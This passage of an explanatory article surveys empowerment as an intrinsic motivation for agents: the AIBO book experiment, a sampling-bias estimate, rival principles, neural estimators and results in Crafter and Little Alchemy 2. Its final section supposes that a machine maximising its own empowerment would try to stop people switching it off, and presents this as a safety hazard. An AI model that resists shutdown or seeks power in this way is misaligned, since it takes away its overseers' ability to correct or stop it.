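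In a two-dimensional world, the selected bodies averaged 700 points across the tasks, against 329 for random bodies and about 645 for bodies chosen by two methods that had access to the task rewards. A hand-designed body scored 847. When Hejna and colleagues selected only for variety in the end states, regardless of whether the actions controlled them, the score fell to 360. This supports the idea that controllable variety is what matters, at least for locomotion. For pushing boxes, variety alone did equally well. When the search began from a good existing design, the selected bodies scored hardly better than random variations on it.

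This is still indirect evidence for the sensor experiment. Hejna and colleagues evolved bodies and tested them on tasks rather than survival. Their measure gives every action the same probability, whereas empowerment uses the distribution that gives the highest value. They also chose which variables counted as the end state, and used the boxes' positions when the later task was to push them.

### A robot dog and a book

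In simulations, researchers can put the system back into the same state and try another action. They can't do that with a physical robot, so Klyubin and colleagues designed the AIBO experiment to make each action a fresh trial.

The robot lay on a desk and moved only its head. Every two seconds it tilted its head to a random angle, and just before the next tilt it recorded the distance measured by an infrared sensor pointing straight ahead. Two seconds was long enough for the effect of earlier tilts to disappear. The sensor had a range of less than a metre and was noisy, partly because of reflections from the desk. For 100 actions in every 200, the experimenters kept a book in front of the robot. The run lasted 1,000 actions, a little over half an hour.

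The researchers sorted the tilts and distances into equal bins, using every combination of 2 to 15 bins for each, and calculated one-step empowerment for all 196. The book changes how a tilt affects the distance reading, so knowing whether the book is there increases empowerment. The robot has no book sensor, but its record of tilts and distances contains traces of the book's presence.

To extract them, Klyubin and colleagues used a context automaton, the small machine they had proposed for compressing an agent's history. Here it had two internal states. At each step, the action, the sensor reading and the current state determine whether it stays in that state or switches to the other. A useful machine might switch when a certain tilt gives an unusually short distance, switch back when the same tilt gives a long one, and otherwise stay put. The rule is a table with one entry for each combination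 of tilt, distance and current state. With two bins each for tilt and distance, the table has 8 entries and there are 256 possible machines. With 15 bins each, it has 450 entries and there are far too many machines to try them all, so the researchers again used an evolutionary search.

They scored each machine by

F = E(C) − β I(A; C), with β = 1.

E(C) is contextual empowerment, with the machine's state C as the context. The second term is the mutual information between that state and the robot's next action A. In theory it is zero because the tilts were random, but in a finite record the two can be correlated by chance. The penalty discourages machines that raise their score through such correlations.

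| Context | Empowerment across all binnings (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 |
| Whether the book is present | 0.61 to 2.15 |
| State of the best evolved automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 |

The ranges overlap because the number of bins affects empowerment much more than the book does, so comparisons are meaningful only within a single binning. Where knowing about the book raised empowerment substantially, the search usually found a machine that raised it nearly as much. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that the machine's state had become an indirect sensor for the book, although the search used only data available to the robot.

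They describe this as a rudimentary kind of "meaning". The book is relevant to the robot because it changes how the robot's actions affect its sensor readings. An object that made no such difference would not count as part of the context. Salge and colleagues similarly define the ideal context as the simplest one that gives the agent as much empowerment as knowing the complete state of the world. If only the book mattered here, the ideal context would be a single yes-or-no fact about the book.

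### How much of the gain is real?

Tilt and distance have 15 bins each, which makes 225 combinations. 1,000 actions therefore give an average of between four and five observations per combination, and about half that when a context divides the record in two. The paper's penalty addresses chance correlations between actions and context, but not the effect of having so few observations on the empowerment values. The following estimate of that effect is a rough calculation from the paper's numbers, not a published result.

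Information calculated directly from observed frequencies tends to come out too high, because chance irregularities look like real dependence. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, show that this bias grows with the number of bins and shrinks as samples are added. A common approximation is the Miller–Madow formula, which *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* applies to people's choices in a perception experiment:

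bias ≈ (|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) / (2N ln 2).

Here |A| and |S| are the numbers of bins and N is the number of samples. With 15 bins each and 1,000 samples, the bias is about 0.14 bits. If a context splits the record into two halves of 500 samples, the bias in each half, and therefore the average, is about 0.28 bits. Even a context assigned by coin toss could therefore appear to add about 0.14 bits.

The estimated bias is as large as some of the effects in question. Empowerment without context never exceeded 2.03 bits, so knowing about the book added at least 0.12 bits in the binning where it gave 2.15. The formula probably overstates the bias if many combinations of tilt and distance could never occur. On the other hand, empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, and the search picks the best of many machines on the same record. Both steps favour chance irregularities in that record.

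The coarse binnings are more trustworthy because, with two bins each, the bias is below 0.001 bits. The lowest value in the table, 0.52 bits, probably comes from a coarse binning, where the book added at least 0.09 bits and the evolved machine at least 0.04. So the effect is probably real, but its size at fine resolutions is uncertain. The researchers could have checked it by evolving the machine on one part of the record and scoring it on another, but the paper describes no such check.

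The design had another limit that more data would not remove. The experimenters planted a single hidden factor with two values, kept it fixed for 100 actions at a time, and searched for it with a two-state machine. A robot in an ordinary room would face many changing factors at once and would have to find out how many states it needed. The AIBO also never used what the search found, because its tilts were random throughout. Salge and colleagues called the experiment a "basic proof-of-principle" in 2013, when there was still very little other experience with empowerment on real robots.

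## Is keeping options open a general motivation?

In the experiments, empowerment often ranked states, sensors and moves sensibly. Klyubin and colleagues admit they had no obvious reason to expect this, since the formula contains no notion of good or bad. Their explanation is that an agent with many options is ready for goals it doesn't have yet.

### Waiting for an unknown goal

Suppose the task is to make the pole on the cart fall to the right. An agent that follows empowerment will fail, because it keeps the pole upright. But an upright pole can easily fall to the right, while a pole that already lies on the right won't come up again. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that a highly empowered state is a good place to wait for a goal that may appear suddenly. Once the agent knows the goal, it needs a guide other than empowerment.

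In a deterministic world, keeping options open is the best preparation for an unknown goal if the goal is equally likely to be any of N outcomes. An agent that can reach K of them within its horizon has a K/N chance of meeting the goal. Its empowerment is log₂ K, so the state with the highest empowerment also gives the best chance of success. This may not hold if some goals are likelier than others. A state with eight reachable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment and a state with two has 1 bit, but the second state gives a better chance of success if the goal is nearly always one of its two outcomes and the first state can reach neither.

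When actions are noisy, agents with the same average chance of reaching a goal can have different empowerment, even if all goals are equally likely. An agent with two actions that each produce their intended result 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of empowerment. If one action always works and the other works 80% of the time, the average chance of success is still 90%, but empowerment is 0.62 bits.

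In a simulation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a score that rises with an agent's average chance of reaching its goal. Each state offered eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities, and any of the five could be the goal. Across 1,000 environments of 50 states each, the average rank correlation between empowerment and the score was 0.58, which means that they agreed on the better of two states from the same environment about 79% of the time. Empowerment is a useful guess under these conditions, but they favour it because the agent might want any of the outcomes.

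### What evolution might do with it

Klyubin and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of their principle. The strong form, which they think unlikely, is that organisms measure their empowerment and maximise it. The weak form is that evolution produces organisms that behave approximately as if they did. The researchers compare this to neurons, which seem to transmit information efficiently although no neuron calculates a channel capacity.

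They also sketch how this could come about. An animal that has to keep itself alive must withstand disturbances, so selection favours senses that detect dangerous disturbances and limbs that can counteract them. Animals should tend to lose senses whose input they can't influence, such as eyes in total darkness, and actions whose effects they can't perceive. A bird can't influence the length of the day, yet uses it to time its migration. In the 2008 paper's terms, day length could still count as context if it changes what the bird's actions achieve.

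Once such guidance has become a drive such as hunger, the animal doesn't have to compute empowerment. This makes the weak form plausible but hard to test, because a hungry animal behaves the same way whether its hunger began as an approximation to empowerment or evolved directly because hungry ancestors survived. Klyubin and colleagues offer a principle without a specific biological mechanism, and hope it will help researchers make predictions. A convincing prediction would specify in advance which variables a species should regulate, given its body and habitat.

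### Options nobody wants, and options nobody uses

Empowerment gives useless and valuable options the same weight. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an agent could become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because it is easy to operate and responds predictably. A dial that the agent can turn to any of 1,000 positions in one action offers almost 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 5.93 bits for five steps on an open grid.

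Klyubin and colleagues can reply that they intend empowerment for situations without "overwhelming imprinted drives", so a hungry animal would leave the dial alone. They also suggest that evolution has adapted an animal's senses to relevant disturbances, so the differences it can perceive already tend to matter to it. That argument does not apply to a newly built robot, which has no evolutionary history.

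Belikov doubts that a better information measure would solve the problem for artificial agents and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes movements less predictable, an agent that plays with the switch for too long loses empowerment, which gives it a reason to look for food. Belikov proposes this as an experiment and reports no results. It would also require a horizon long enough to include the point when energy runs low.

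An agent may also collect options and never use them, like a miser who won't spend money because spending leaves fewer choices. Klyubin and colleagues answer with the example of a predator. Hunting uses time and energy, which lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term, but eating the prey prolongs its life and so increases what it can do later. They argue that with a long enough horizon, empowerment covers the pursuit of specific targets, at least for systems that have to sustain themselves.

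The answer works for goals that eventually give the agent more options, but reproduction often doesn't. Most Pacific salmon die after spawning, so spawning doesn't increase the fish's own empowerment over any time horizon. This is a serious gap in a theory about evolution, because selection favours animals that leave descendants, including those that give up their own future to do so.

### The corridor problem

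With a horizon of two steps, the grid agent from the box experiment can reach 13 cells from the middle of an open room, so its empowerment there is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, it can reach only its own cell and two in each direction, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a long corridor led to a second room full of boxes the agent could push, its empowerment would be higher in that room. But an agent under greedy control would never get there, because entering the corridor lowers its empowerment.

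Greedy control is part of the problem. An agent that adds up empowerment over a whole journey can accept a temporary loss. Over ten steps in the corridor, it loses about 14 bits in total compared with staying put. If the second room provides one bit more per step, the agent makes up the loss after 14 steps there. However, it has to know about the second room beforehand.

Computing empowerment over a longer horizon takes much more work because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five possible moves, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv call the horizon the main free variable of their model, and their predator example requires a long one.

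### Rival principles

Researchers have proposed several other motivations that need no set task. Klyubin and colleagues compare empowerment with predictive information and homeokinesis. Predictive information measures how much an agent's past sensations reveal about its future ones. Homeokinesis is a related method that keeps a robot active while keeping its behaviour predictable to the robot itself. Both depend on what the agent actually does, whereas empowerment depends on what it could do and includes only information that comes from its own actions.

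Predictive information can be high when empowerment is zero. Suppose a camera is pointed at a light that steps through four colours in a fixed order. Each colour determines the next, so the camera has 2 bits of predictive information, but it has no empowerment because it can't affect the light.

Two newer rivals to empowerment are active inference and the maximum occupancy principle. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that reduce its uncertainty and lead to observations it expects or prefers, such as a normal body temperature. Under maximum occupancy, an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, and it avoids death because death would end that variety.

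Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy as ways of seeking variety under a constraint. In empowerment, the agent's own actions must explain the variety in its sensations. In active inference, the agent's preferences constrain the variety. Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy also contains a hidden constraint, since its apparently purposeful behaviour depends on the agent staying alive.

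Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the three on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent could hold up to 30 units of energy and could no longer move once it ran out. Each step used one unit, and a meal restored 15. Either food source could be empty, and the agent had to go there to find out.

The empowerment agent went to one food source and stayed near it, although nobody had told it to eat. This looks like hunger emerging from empowerment, but food may have attracted the agent in the same way as a pushable box. The agent's observations included its energy level, so near food it could influence its energy as well as its position.

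The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with a similar lifespan. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote give no such figure for empowerment, and their comparison with it was uneven. The sources were eight steps apart, but the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, to limit computation, while the other two looked about 100 steps ahead. The short horizon may not fully explain why the empowerment agent settled at a single source, since an active inference agent that always took its best action did the same despite looking much further ahead.

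Empowerment can also be useful without serving as a motivation. A paper by Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), *Active Inference*, uses it to measure how much agency simulated agents have in a small maze. The agents choose their actions by active inference. Polani and the neuroscientist Karl Friston are among the paper's co-authors.

### Learning to estimate empowerment

Computing what an agent could do requires knowing the results of actions it doesn't take. Klyubin and colleagues concede that this makes empowerment much harder to compute than competing measures. In most of their experiments, they used a "detachable" model of the world that they could reset, and an agent without one can't easily use empowerment to explore.

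In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende published a way to estimate empowerment with neural networks. One network proposes action sequences. Another sees the situation before and after, and guesses which sequence the agent performed. Their method uses the inequality

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | s, S′)],

where s is the starting state, S′ is the later state, E is an average, and q is the probability that the guessing network gives to the sequence the agent really performed. If there are four equally likely sequences and the network always identifies the right one with certainty, the estimate is 2 bits. If it gives each sequence a probability of 1/4 whatever happens, the estimate is zero. A poor network makes the estimate too low on average, never too high.

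The method removed the need to list every sequence, but it didn't work reliably. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version for comparison and found that it failed to identify the upright position as the best one for a pendulum. In two larger tasks with a simulated walking robot, the agent mostly stood still.

Ji and colleagues replaced fixed action sequences with skills, which are behaviours that can adjust to events along the way. A network predicts which skill the agent used from its starting and ending states. A state has high empowerment if the agent can carry out many recognisably different skills from there. A separate policy learns to reach such states, and because it maximises a long-run total, it can accept temporary drops in empowerment that greedy control would avoid.

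They tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and fight zombies. The agent spent 100 steps seeking empowerment, then up to 900 carrying out a randomly chosen skill. It unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. The design deals with the miser's problem by having one policy build up options and another use them, though the agent doesn't choose the skill for a purpose.

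This is the strongest evidence so far that empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a complex setting, but the researchers' design helped considerably. They counted only changes to the agent's inventory because otherwise, they explain, the agent might value control over its health and learn skills that lower it. More than half of Crafter's achievements consist of collecting or making an item, so this choice steered the agent towards much of what the score measures. A variant whose reward no longer estimated empowerment by the end of training did even better, with more than nine achievements.

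Ji and colleagues also show agents building a shelter and avoiding enemies without any reward for survival. This fits the idea that a dead agent has no empowerment, although each of these examples comes from a single training run. To train the guessing network, however, the researchers had to copy game states and try new skills from each copy, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step they counted. A physical robot can't do this unless it has a good model of its surroundings.

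### Evidence from people

People know a great deal about their surroundings, and a large study of a video game suggests they use this knowledge to seek empowerment. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. They tended to prefer objects that looked likely to lead to many more objects, rather than simply trying for any combination that would work. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, where everyday knowledge couldn't help players guess which objects might combine.

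Brändle and colleagues estimated how many further objects each object would make possible, a measure closer to mobility in Othello than to channel capacity. The game also consists of making new objects, so a player who wants to do well has good reason to prefer versatile ones. The study shows that people look for options when options are useful. This is compatible with the weak form of the principle, but it doesn't show that people value options for their own sake.

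### Whose options count?

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for someone who doesn't know what to do: choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". AI safety researchers regard the same tendency in machines as a hazard. Resources and control keep options open, as holding the pole upright does, and so help with almost any goal. A capable machine may therefore seek them whatever its purpose, a prediction known as instrumental convergence.

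Empowerment makes keeping options open the objective itself. The formula includes only one agent's options, although one agent often gains control at another's expense, as chimpanzees do when they rise in rank. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent's empowerment falls to zero when it dies, because all its actions then have the same effect. Switching off a machine also reduces its empowerment to zero, so a machine that maximised its own empowerment over a long enough horizon would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

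Some researchers have proposed machines that maximise a human's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of an assistant that chooses between two interfaces for a person who has three steps to act and wants one of four things. One interface has seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment picks the useless switches because they allow more histories.

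Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but the 2008 formula, which depends only on the final state, leads to the same choice. Three steps with the switches can end in 64 patterns (6 bits), compared with five end states (2.32 bits) for the interface that works.

They contrast empowerment with a measure of how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. This measure correctly favours the working interface, though they don't claim that it would be a safe objective by itself. Someone also has to decide which goals belong on the list, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv designed empowerment to work without such a list.
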